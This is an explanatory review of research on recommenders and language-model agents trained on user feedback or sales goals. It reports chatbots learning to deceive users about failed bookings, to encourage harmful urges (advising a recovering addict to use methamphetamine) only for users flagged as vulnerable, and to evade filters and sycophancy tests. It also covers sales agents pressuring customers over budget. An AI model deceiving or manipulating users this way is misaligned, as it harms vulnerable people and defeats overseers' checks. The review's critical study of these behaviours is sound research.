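Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for how their simulated users changed, but a company does not know how its real customers will change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate this from past choices before releasing a new recommender, and train the recommender to avoid causing suspicious changes.

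They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes are a direction, like a compass bearing. Each item is also a direction, and an item *x* is worth *u* · *x* to a user with tastes *u*, so she gets more from items closer to her tastes. She picks from a list at random, with probability proportional to e^(β*u* · *x*) and to how common the item is in the list, so better matches are more likely. A higher β means that she follows her tastes more consistently.

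A simulated user's tastes drift towards those she expects the recommender to satisfy more easily. This assumption comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulation also makes users more consistent in two regions of the compass, which gives a recommender an incentive to move users there.

The basic reward was engagement, meaning how much the user valued the chosen items when she chose them. A recommender that planned ahead drove users away from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region. One that looked only a single step ahead did the same, but less strongly.

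Carroll and colleagues did not try to define which changes are bad. Instead they named two "safe shifts", courses that a user's tastes could take without much cause for worry, and measured how far her tastes had departed from them. In one, her tastes stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would have if she had seen random lists, which serves as a stand-in for having no recommender at all. The measure is

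distance = sum over all choices of (value of the item under her actual tastes − value of the same item under her "safe" tastes)

Suppose a recommender has turned a user's tastes by 90 degrees and now shows her items that match them perfectly. Each item is worth 1 to her now but would have been worth 0 under her original tastes, so each adds 1 to the distance from those tastes.

To penalise such changes, the researchers trained a recommender on the sum of three scores: the value of the chosen items under the user's current tastes, under her original tastes, and under the tastes she would have developed from random lists. These were the results:

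| Value of the chosen items under | One step ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, leaving the company with less than if its recommender had never planned ahead. A company that earns money from engagement would need some other reason to use the penalty.

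All these scores use the users' true tastes, which a company cannot see. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer tastes from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender that planned ahead served users' original tastes. The estimated value of that recommender's items under those tastes was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

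The method is also limited because it needs an assumption about how tastes produce choices and, as Ashton and Franklin later objected, it penalises welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that recommenders in real settings will not always do so.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

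These recommenders could only choose from a menu, whereas a chatbot can write anything, including things its designers never thought of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns if its developer trains it to get a thumbs-up from users, the equivalent here of an acceptance.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

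1. The chatbot talked to simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations for them.
2. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They used this indirect method because the simulators were very bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, as real users do.
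4. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

They stopped when the ratings stopped rising, as a company might. The users came in four kinds of situation:

| Situation | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
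| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, table or ticket, when the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | Say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Guidance on whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | A view on a contested topic | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's opinion |

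In each situation, the simulated users gave higher ratings to the harmful behaviour or its results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the details are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a risky habit had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

The chatbot found the harmful replies within a few rounds of training, even though it behaved well almost everywhere at the start and could discover a more rewarding reply only by happening to produce one. The same thing happened with three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than three times as many as the Llama model.

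The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and a reward for the next reply or two was enough to produce harm, although theoretical work often treats long-term planning as the main danger. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible when a booking fails, because the customer cannot see the failure, but less plausible in therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and kept a minority who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others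 as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while still advising the other 98% appropriately.

A group this small can matter because the chatbot could tell its members from other users. Suppose that encouraging a harmful urge raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers any other user's by 3. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 2.88 points per user. One that encouraged only the vulnerable 2% would gain an average of 0.06, a small gain that no loss in ratings would offset.

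One of their test cases is Pedro, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and can hardly stay awake at work. The researchers gave a chatbot two versions of him with the same history and message but different notes. In one set, he depended on the chatbot's guidance, and in the other he was willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family. The chatbot told the first Pedro to take a small dose to get through the week. It warned the second against a relapse and discussed other ways to cope.

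The word "gullible" might have been too obvious a hint, so the researchers replaced it, this time making half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to tell them apart faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who did not reward harmful behavior.

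The chatbot had in effect learned what persuades whom, but no part of the system stored these persuasion profiles, so an auditor looking for a database of them would not have found one.

### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. First they mixed in ordinary safety training, using public datasets of better and worse answers. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

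They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking situation, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that a failed booking had gone through, but it learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to make the trip at all. The judge model let much of this steering through, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter had removed one way to earn a good rating, but the chatbot was still trained to earn good ratings, so it learned another.

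Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations may not be enough either. In the therapy and political situations, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully by training on the borderline cases that remained.

Standard safety tests largely failed to detect the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one. The other measures whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. A third test counts toxic sentences. Scores often barely changed even when every user had rewarded harm. When 2% of users had done so, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores but didn't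 make it much safer.

This is probably because the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could check for it by examining replies to the kinds of users in the training data, but an outside tester does not have that data. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a related difficulty with leading models, whose ranking on manipulation in one task does not carry over to others. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about a different use.

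Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasons before replying, it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. With Pedro, the dependent user, it also mentioned keeping him coming back. The researchers warn against treating this text as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its reply.

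### Selling to simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to win customers, voters and social media users. They reported that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The title refers to gaining competitive success by giving up safe and honest behaviour.

For the sales task, El and Zou had a model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and write two short pitches. They instructed it to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. Each customer had a short biography, and the two that El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou then trained the model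 on the pitch that most of the customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

To count deception, the researchers asked GPT-4o, in wording based on US consumer law, whether each sales pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example of misrepresentation, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

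El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the results for 1,024 products that were not in the training data. A win rate of 50% would mean that customers liked the trained and untrained models' pitches equally.

| Customers | Model | Trained on | Win rate of trained model | Deceptive pitches, before and after |
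|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Demographics | Llama | Choices | 58.8% | 2.44% → 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama | Choices and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% → 3.58% |
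| Demographics | Qwen | Choices | 54.0% | 1.17% → 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% → 1.23% |

The headline figures are weaker than they sound. The "6.3% increase in sales" is a win rate 6.3 percentage points above an even split. Every customer had to buy one of the two products, so the figure does not show that anyone bought more. The "14.0% rise" in deception is a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different versions of the training, and the version with the 56.3% win rate raised deception by only 5.7%.

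Three extra pitches could be due to chance. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on each model and averaged the results. In two of the runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run.

Other rows of the table give better evidence. Llama's deception rate rose by nearly half when it trained on the choices and comments of the demographic customers, and all three runs after training had higher rates than all three before. The rate also rose in all eight rows, although some of the increases are tiny and the rows are not independent, because each "before" figure is used for two of them. But larger gains in sales did not consistently come with larger increases in deception. Qwen became more deceptive with the biographical customers while its sales barely rose, whereas with the demographic customers its sales rose much more and its deception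 hardly changed.

The results for social media are less consistent. El and Zou counted any number that did not appear in the source article as disinformation, and reported that disinformation rose by 188.6% when Qwen learned to attract likes. The trained model's rate was 4.79% with both kinds of audience, but the untrained model's rate was 1.66% in one set of tests and 2.70% in the other, so the rise was either 189% or 77%, depending on the set. Llama's disinformation fell with both audiences. In the election task, populist language increased in every comparison, but disinformation did not increase on average with the demographic voters.

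El and Zou also tested one of the trained sales models on people. They showed 49 pairs of pitches to paid online participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. Those 38 preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The calculated odds against chance are very high, but the calculation assumes that the choices were independent. They were not, because each person made about 24 of them and everyone in a group judged the same pairs. The result supports the claim that persuasiveness carried over from simulated to real readers, but the test did not measure whether people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

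### Tests in 2026

Later work mostly reports similar results, with one clear exception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained only to persuade can misbehave without being told to, and that suitable safeguards can reduce the misbehaviour. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested and fine-tuned language models as bargaining agents. It found strategic deception and warned of the same risk wherever companies train agents to maximise financial gain.

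The exception is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). In one experiment, 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points when the reward favoured the business, and lowered it by two when the reward favoured honesty. Neither change was statistically clear. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, deceived in 21% of cases before training, in 23% to 25% after training that favoured the business, and in 17% to 18% after training that favoured honesty. The paper calls this only suggestive. It also cautions that its small training runs do not rule out a larger effect from other kinds of training.

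The same paper found that some training made a model's lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. El and Zou counted how many pitches were deceptive, so they would have missed such a change.

Stronger models may deceive without this training. *Evolving Deception* (2026) has language models bid against one another for work. It mainly studies how deception develops as the models adapt over repeated rounds, but deception was already common before any adaptation. In single-round bidding, with instructions that did not mention deception, GPT-5 had a deception rate of 94% and Grok had a rate of 86%. These rates are not comparable with El and Zou's 2% or 3%, because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. However, they suggest that a simulation that starts from a well-behaved model, as Williams and colleagues' did, covers only one of the ways a deceptive agent can arise.

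### From simulated users to real ones

The experiments show that a bad incentive can be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Neither the polarising recommender nor the therapy chatbot was instructed to harm anyone, but common training methods produced harmful strategies because the feedback rewarded them. These results are evidence against the claim that such behaviour requires a malicious designer or a system that plans far ahead.

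These simulations don't measure how often this would happen with real users, because their designers decide how the simulated users respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing posts polarise people. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure rather than measuring it in a population. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because their result requires only a small minority of users who reward harmful replies. But those users must also give feedback, and the system must be able to recognise them.

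Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with users than with paid raters, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. El and Zou note that real customers, unlike simulated ones, can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a seller for making things up, which might reduce the deception. For example, a buyer can return the silicone case after discovering that it is not silicone.

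Developers are also making simulators more realistic. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write replies that a judge model could not distinguish from a particular real user's. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator, built from a pool of 2.5 million users and 636 million recorded events, that predicts whether someone will like, share, save or dislike the next item.

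Such a simulator may predict responses to familiar content well, but a system in training will try messages unlike any in the records, and for those the simulator has to extrapolate. The simulator also learns from what people did, so if some of the recorded likes and purchases were unwanted, an accurate simulator will reproduce them. A system trained on it will then count them as successes.

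## How persuasive recommendation agents are built and scored

The trained sellers in El and Zou's experiment each wrote a single pitch before the customer chose. Other agents hold a conversation in which they ask what a customer wants, recommend something and argue for it if she hesitates. Researchers usually publish such an agent with the scores on which it beats its rivals. These scores deserve as much attention as the design, because whoever builds the next agent will try to improve on them.

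### An agent that sells over budget

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents*, present CSI, a language model that sells clothing and electronics by chat. Each time the customer writes, CSI goes through these steps:

1. It updates a profile of her preferences, personality, expected price range and the item she is considering.
2. It writes a note on what the profile still lacks and what to do next.
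3. It picks one of four actions: ask about her preferences, narrow down the product category, suggest items or persuade.
4. To persuade, it looks up a more expensive alternative to the item she is considering and argues for it with one of five appeals: the item's special advantages, its match with her preferences, emotion, factual evidence or other buyers' ratings.

In one sample conversation, a simulated customer wants a cosy winter top, prefers wool or fleece, and expects to pay between $29.99 and $31.92. She asks what an $18.75 turtleneck is made of. CSI leaves the question unanswered and recommends a $54.50 pullover, on the grounds that cotton suits her preference for warm materials. It then adds that the cheaper top may be less warm, and she chooses the pullover, which costs 71% more than the most she expected to pay.

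An optional memory lets CSI use what it learns from one customer to sell to another. Whenever a customer accepts an item over their budget, CSI stores their profile and the argument that worked. Before it tries to persuade a new customer, it finds the most similar stored profiles and adds those examples to its instructions. Versions with this memory sold over-budget items more often than a version without it, and storing the full wording of the argument worked better than storing only the type of appeal. The memory doesn't include refusals or sales within budget, so CSI can't use it to learn which appeals put customers off or when a cheaper item suited them.

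### What the two scores imply together

Kim and colleagues tested CSI on simulated customers, each based on a real person's Amazon purchases and reviews. They used GPT-4 to infer each person's tastes, reasons for buying and decision-making style, and they set each customer's budget based on the prices of that person's past purchases.

The first score, the success rate, is the share of customers who accept an item. The second is the Sales-Win-Rate:

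Sales-Win-Rate = accepted items that exceed the customer's budget / all accepted items

A higher rate counts as better because it is treated as a sign of persuasive skill and potential profit. Multiplying this rate by the success rate gives the share of all customers who bought over budget, and subtracting that share from the success rate gives the share who bought within it. The table shows the results for clothing. The last two columns are approximate because the published scores are averages over groups of customers.

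| Agent | Success rate | Sales-Win-Rate | Bought over budget | Bought within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCRS, a plain agent | 0.286 | 0.154 | 4% | 24% |
| PC-CRS, which checks its claims | 0.280 | 0.719 | 20% | 8% |
| CSI without its profile | 0.347 | 0.627 | 22% | 13% |
| CSI | 0.478 | 0.849 | 41% | 7% |

CSI made about 19 more sales per 100 customers than the plain agent, but 17 fewer within budget. Scoring by the last column would put the plain agent first in this table and CSI last.

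The profile's effect is clearer in the electronics results. Adding it barely changed how often customers bought (the overall success rate went from 0.501 to 0.503), although the figures for the separate customer groups suggest a gain nearer three percentage points. But the Sales-Win-Rate rose from 0.500 to 0.791, meaning that about four in five purchases were over budget, up from one in two.

Changing the language model inside CSI had the opposite effect. The success rate was 0.47 with both GPT-3.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen. With GPT-3.5 the Sales-Win-Rate was 0.80, whereas with R1-Distill-Qwen only 43% of purchases were over budget. Many shoppers would prefer the R1-Distill-Qwen version, but it scores worse under the paper's metrics.

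These numbers do not show that CSI harmed its simulated customers. Their budgets are expected price ranges, sometimes as narrow as $17.75 to $18.75 for a T-shirt, and a shopper might gladly pay $21.99 for a better one, as a simulated customer does in another sample conversation. The plain agent is not a neutral comparison either, because it was also instructed to recommend one item within budget and argue for another above it. But the Sales-Win-Rate counts every purchase over budget as a success, whether the customer found something better or gave in.

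The simulated customers also had little reason to refuse. They were instructed that their willingness to buy was low at first but that the seller's explanations could influence it, and they were not instructed to keep to their budget. Kim and colleagues checked the simulation against human judgment. Paid online workers read conversations in which the simulated customer had accepted an item, and they agreed with its decisions more than 90% of the time. But the workers were imagining themselves as someone else and were not spending their own money, and the check did not include conversations that ended in refusal.

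### Ten years with the same customer

The insurance agent MERIT, built by Kirti and colleagues, returns to the same customer every year. Its simulated customers come from PERSIST, a dataset of 643 renewal conversations between 2015 and 2025. PERSIST has 60 customers, each defined by a type (such as sceptical or budget-conscious), a dominant personality trait and an income level. Between renewals, a customer may, for example, lose her job, which makes her more sensitive to price, or have a bad experience with a claim, which lowers her trust.

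MERIT keeps four records for each year:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Session | A summary of the conversation and whether the customer accepted |
| Customer's state | Her trust, price sensitivity, readiness to decide and responsiveness to different appeals |
| Appeals | A weight for each appeal, which rises when she seems close to buying |
| Concessions | The opening price, the discounts she asked for, the agent's offers and which concessions worked |

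Trust and price sensitivity change gradually. After each turn,

new value = γ × old value + (1 − γ) × latest signal

If γ is 0.9 and a customer's trust is 0.5, a completely trusting statement (a signal of 1) raises it only to 0.55.

The weights for appeals depend on "decision readiness", a language model's estimate of how close the customer is to committing. When her average readiness over the last few turns is high, the appeal in use gains weight. A customer who already intended to renew would be ready from the start, so any appeal the agent used would get undeserved credit.

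MERIT also has a library of worked examples for each customer. The agent's language model wrote three possible replies for every turn in the earliest 80% of the customer's conversations. GPT-5 then scored the replies for persuasive quality and explained why the best one worked. In later conversations, the agent receives the eight explanations most relevant to what the customer has just said. MERIT stores everything it learns as readable records instead of changing the language model, so an auditor could inspect them. This was not possible with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback.

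An agent that remembers a customer's accident need not ask about it again and can suggest cover that fits. But its record of concessions also shows how small a discount she accepted last time, which could be used against her. In years with a major or adverse event, MERIT's strategy scores moved slightly towards emotional appeals (+0.034) and away from logical ones (−0.027). This suggests that the system may use more emotion with people who have just had a bad year.

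### Does MERIT's context score offset the pressure to sell?

Kirti and colleagues mainly measure persuasion with the Persuasive Appeal Score, for which another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates from 1 to 5 how well a reply advances the persuasive goal. With a small language model, MERIT scored 4.10, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. With a larger model, the scores were 4.74 and 3.52. Human judges also compared MERIT with rival systems on "goal advancement", meaning progress towards a purchase. Against one rival, MERIT won 51 of 75 comparisons and lost 15. The simulated customers accepted between 70% and 83% of the time each year.

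A second rating, the Context Alignment Score, measures how well a reply answers the customer's request while respecting her implicit needs, her persona's constraints and "negotiation boundaries". MERIT also scored higher on this rating, with 3.56 against 2.57 for the small model and 4.75 against 3.64 for the larger one. The judge evidently did not think that MERIT had become more persuasive by ignoring the customer's situation.

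However, the score is a weak check on pressure. It combines respect for boundaries, relevance and personal fit into one number, so a reply that answers the question well but keeps pressing after a refusal could still score highly. It also rates each reply separately, so it does not count how often the agent returns to an offer the customer has declined. The score also did not affect which examples went into the library, because GPT-5 chose them for their persuasive quality.

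### Truthful persuasion

Requiring agents to tell the truth might prevent them from pressuring users. PC-CRS, which had the second-highest Sales-Win-Rate in CSI's clothing test, was designed to tell the truth. In *Beyond Persuasion*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024) built it to recommend films after noticing that agents based on language models made false claims to persuade people, such as describing *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy.

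PC-CRS first retrieves facts about the film and picks one of six appeals, such as logic, emotion or other viewers' ratings. It then writes an explanation, and a critic step compares each claim with those facts. If the critic finds an error, PC-CRS rewrites the explanation, up to twice.

This made the agent both more honest and more persuasive. On one set of film conversations, GPT-4 rated its credibility at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the best rival, and its persuasiveness at 82 against 77. Simulated users accepted a suitable film in 43% of conversations, against 30% for the best rival. Qin and colleagues found that one rival's less credible explanations told users what they wanted to hear, matching the user's own words more closely and the facts about the film less closely. PC-CRS's recommendations were also more accurate, perhaps because false claims no longer muddled the conversation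 it used to infer the user's tastes.

When Qin and colleagues put moderately credible explanations through more rounds of checking, the explanations became more credible but sometimes less persuasive, often because the agent had simply deleted the false parts.

Their persuasiveness score has an odd feature of its own. GPT-4 rates its interest in a film three times: after seeing only the title (*before*), after reading the explanation (*after*), and after seeing full information (*true*). The score is

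persuasiveness = 1 − (*true* − *after*) / (*true* − *before*)

Suppose interest in a film is rated 2 based on the title alone and 4 with full information. An explanation that raises interest to 4 scores 1, which is ideal. One that oversells the film and raises interest to 5 scores 1.5. As written, the formula therefore gives a higher score for exaggerating the merits of a good film. If full information would lower interest in a film, overselling it makes the score negative.

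PC-CRS's results in the CSI comparison suggest that honesty alone does not prevent pressure. Among the purchases it won, 72% in clothing and 74% in electronics were over budget. Kim and colleagues give few details of how they adapted it to sell expensive items, so their set-up may explain part of this. But the result is unsurprising given PC-CRS's design, because its critic receives the product information but not the conversation, and so cannot take into account the customer's budget or any earlier refusal. For example, the critic will approve a description of the $54.50 pullover as cotton if that matches the product page, but it cannot detect that the pullover costs $22.58 more than the customer meant to spend.

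The film recommender in Zhao, Deng and colleagues' *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) can persist without obviously lying. The researchers assign it a film to recommend before the conversation begins. In a sample exchange, the agent mentions that the film is popular, and the simulated user replies that he prefers dramas to action films. The agent recommends the same film again, now stressing its dramatic elements, and he agrees to consider it. Zhao and colleagues present this as adapting to the user. The agent did give him relevant information, but it also made a new appeal for a film he had just turned down, which is mild pressure under the working definition. Agreeable simulated users reached agreement in fewer rounds, though their quick acceptance may reflect politeness more than interest.

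Other designs train the agent directly to choose which appeal to use. *Reinforced Strategy Optimization for Conversational Recommender Systems via Network-of-Experts* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a language model as judge, which raises the problems already described for training on simulated feedback. The agent also retrieves facts, but its strategies don't include dropping a recommendation.

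### Predicting which argument will work

An agent could also write several messages and send the one most likely to persuade a particular person, which requires predicting persuasiveness. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for doing this. The paper uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

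Authors had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments, too many to use at once. A first language model reads the new post and writes a question about its author, such as whether they value individual freedom over collective benefit in healthcare. A search program finds the most relevant items in the author's history. A second model turns these into a short profile, and a third uses the profile to predict whether a given comment will earn a delta. Park and colleagues trained the first two models by rewarding questions and profiles that led to better predictions.

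Using personal history improved the predictions, but they remained poor. With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, the profiles raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds more of the persuasive comments with fewer false alarms. Given one comment that changed the author's mind and one that did not, the predictor ranked them correctly 68% of the time with a profile and 65% without. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, the profiles slightly lowered this ranking accuracy.

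The study also casts doubt on whether a company could compile a persuasion profile once and reuse it anywhere. Demographic profiles usually did worse than the trained ones, and no single kind of information, such as values or personality, helped with every post. When Park and colleagues ranked each author's past comments by how useful they were to each predictor model, two models' top-five lists had only about 1.25 comments in common on average. In Kaptein and Eckles's terms, much of a person's response seems to depend on the particular setting, and some of what a profile captures may be specific to the model that uses it.

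Park and colleagues name targeted marketing as one setting in which a system may need to choose the most persuasive of several messages. They stress in their ethics statement that their own system only makes predictions and does not write persuasive messages, but a language model could easily write them. People on ChangeMyView have asked others to argue with them, and they decide when to award a delta. If a shop applied the method to purchase records, its customers would not have asked for arguments or reported whether they were persuaded.

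### Simulated customers who rarely walk away

Most of these scores depend on simulated customers refusing when real ones would. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this with 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. The study sampled 374 conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next reply. Another model then classified the real and simulated replies by how close the customer seemed to buying.

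| Reply | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| People who never bought: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| People who never bought: considering the offer | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Everyone, after a sales pitch: considering the offer | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Everyone, after a push to close the sale: resisting | 18.9% | 10.7% |

The simulated customer asked about the price where the real one wrote "Busy". The simulator was much more accurate for people who eventually bought than for those who never did. Adding an instruction that the simulated customer could be bored or impatient removed most of the error for people who never bought, but it made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too resistant. Even with this instruction, the simulator could not predict which customers would lose interest.

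Chen concludes that such simulators reward tactics that drive real customers away, but the figures show only that pitching works less well than simulations suggest. After a pitch, real customers still considered the offer 45% of the time and resisted 12% of the time. The evidence comes from a single service, where parents seek matches for their adult children, and a language model classified their responses. If the customers in CSI's tests have the same bias, the 41% who bought over budget is probably too high.

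Some benchmarks try to make the customer harder to persuade. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trained its simulated customer on more than 8,000 conversations with paid workers, but it still scores sales agents on the quality of their selling and on estimated intention to buy. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 12 simulated phone buyers a "hard" budget ceiling, a main fear and a list of phrases that end the conversation.

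One buyer, Rahul, seems to have exceeded even his spending limit. He can spend 15,000 rupees, but the cheapest phone costs 17,999, and four of the five sales agents can't offer a large enough discount to close the gap. Yet the published ranking of agents and buyers implies that he bought in at least 21.7% of his conversations with every agent. Trade-ins may account for some of these sales, and several of the paper's tables disagree with one another, so the figure is uncertain. But the conversion rate, one of the benchmark's main scores, counts each of these sales as a success.

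SmartSalesBench also tested handing the conversation to a store manager if a simulated buyer still showed little interest after five turns. The manager relied on authority and urgency and could offer a bigger discount. In the tests with Llama-3.1-8B, sales hardly changed (25.4% against 24.2%). Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 did not help either (22.9%).

### The case for persuasion, and what the scores omit

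The builders of these agents have a reasonable case, because people often do not know the products they are choosing between, and a list of items that match their stated preferences may not tell them what they need to know. Kim and colleagues argue that an agent should guide customers to informed decisions and justify its recommendations. A shopper who expects to pay $30 for a warm coat may not know what warm coats cost. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that truthful explanations can lead to better recommendations as well as more acceptances. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which also measures how AI sales talk affects real shoppers, suggests that a good agent could favour customers' stated needs over the retailer's margins and warn them about misleading claims.

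Better measures would show whether these agents help people in this way. The simplest is how well recommendations fit the customer's stated limits, and anyone can estimate this from Kim and colleagues' published scores. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, emphasises whether a recommendation satisfies the customer's constraints, and lists overly persuasive recommendations among the possible misuses of such agents. An agent should still be able to mention a better item over budget, but the sale could count as a success only if the agent states the extra cost and the customer explicitly raises her limit.

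How well an item fits the customer's needs is harder to measure, but Kim and colleagues have a partial method. They compared the items that simulated customers accepted with the items that the matching real people had bought. They used this comparison only to check how realistic different versions of the simulated customer were, but they could also use it to compare sales agents.

Researchers could measure how well an agent respects refusals using only the transcripts. They could count how often it recommends an item again after the customer has declined it, and how many messages it sends after she asks it to stop. Teja and colleagues log a "Sales Pressure Index" for every conversation but have left its results for a later paper.

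Measuring regret and returns requires following real customers over time, because a simulated conversation ends soon after the customer agrees to buy. A shop could compare return rates for purchases within and over budget, and ask buyers a month later whether they would make the same choice again. An insurer could count policies that customers cancel early. Return rates alone would underestimate regret, since some people keep things they wish they had not bought because sending them back is too much trouble.

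## Field trials of messages adapted to each person's responses

In field trials, real people can ignore a message, tire of it or leave. Most trials of adapted messages have taken place in health services, and a few in web shops. Comparing a learning system with randomly varied messages is a more demanding test than comparing it with a single fixed message. A learning system varies its messages, and variety alone might hold people's attention, so beating a fixed message does not show that the system has learned anything useful about its users.

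### The email reminder trial

Kaptein and van Halteren ran their email trial with customers of a commercial fitness service, who had to upload the data from their activity monitors. From January to July 2011, new customers received a reminder after three days without an upload and another after six, and then no more until they uploaded again. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of four groups:

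- **Control.** The service's standard reminder, without any special appeal.
- **Best pretested.** One of two appeals to authority, the kind that people had rated most motivating before the trial.
- **Random.** Authority, consensus, scarcity or no appeal, with equal chances.
- **Adaptive.** The same four options, chosen by the bandit algorithm from the customer's response history.

The analysis covered the 1,129 customers who received at least three reminders. A reminder succeeded if the customer uploaded within 24 hours of opening it. Customers counted as dropouts if they did not upload during the last 30 days of the trial. The fourth column of the table shows what the researchers' estimates imply for a customer whose chance of responding starts at 30%.

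| Group | Success rate | Dropout rate | Chance of success after ten more reminders, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.5% | 25.1% | 20% |
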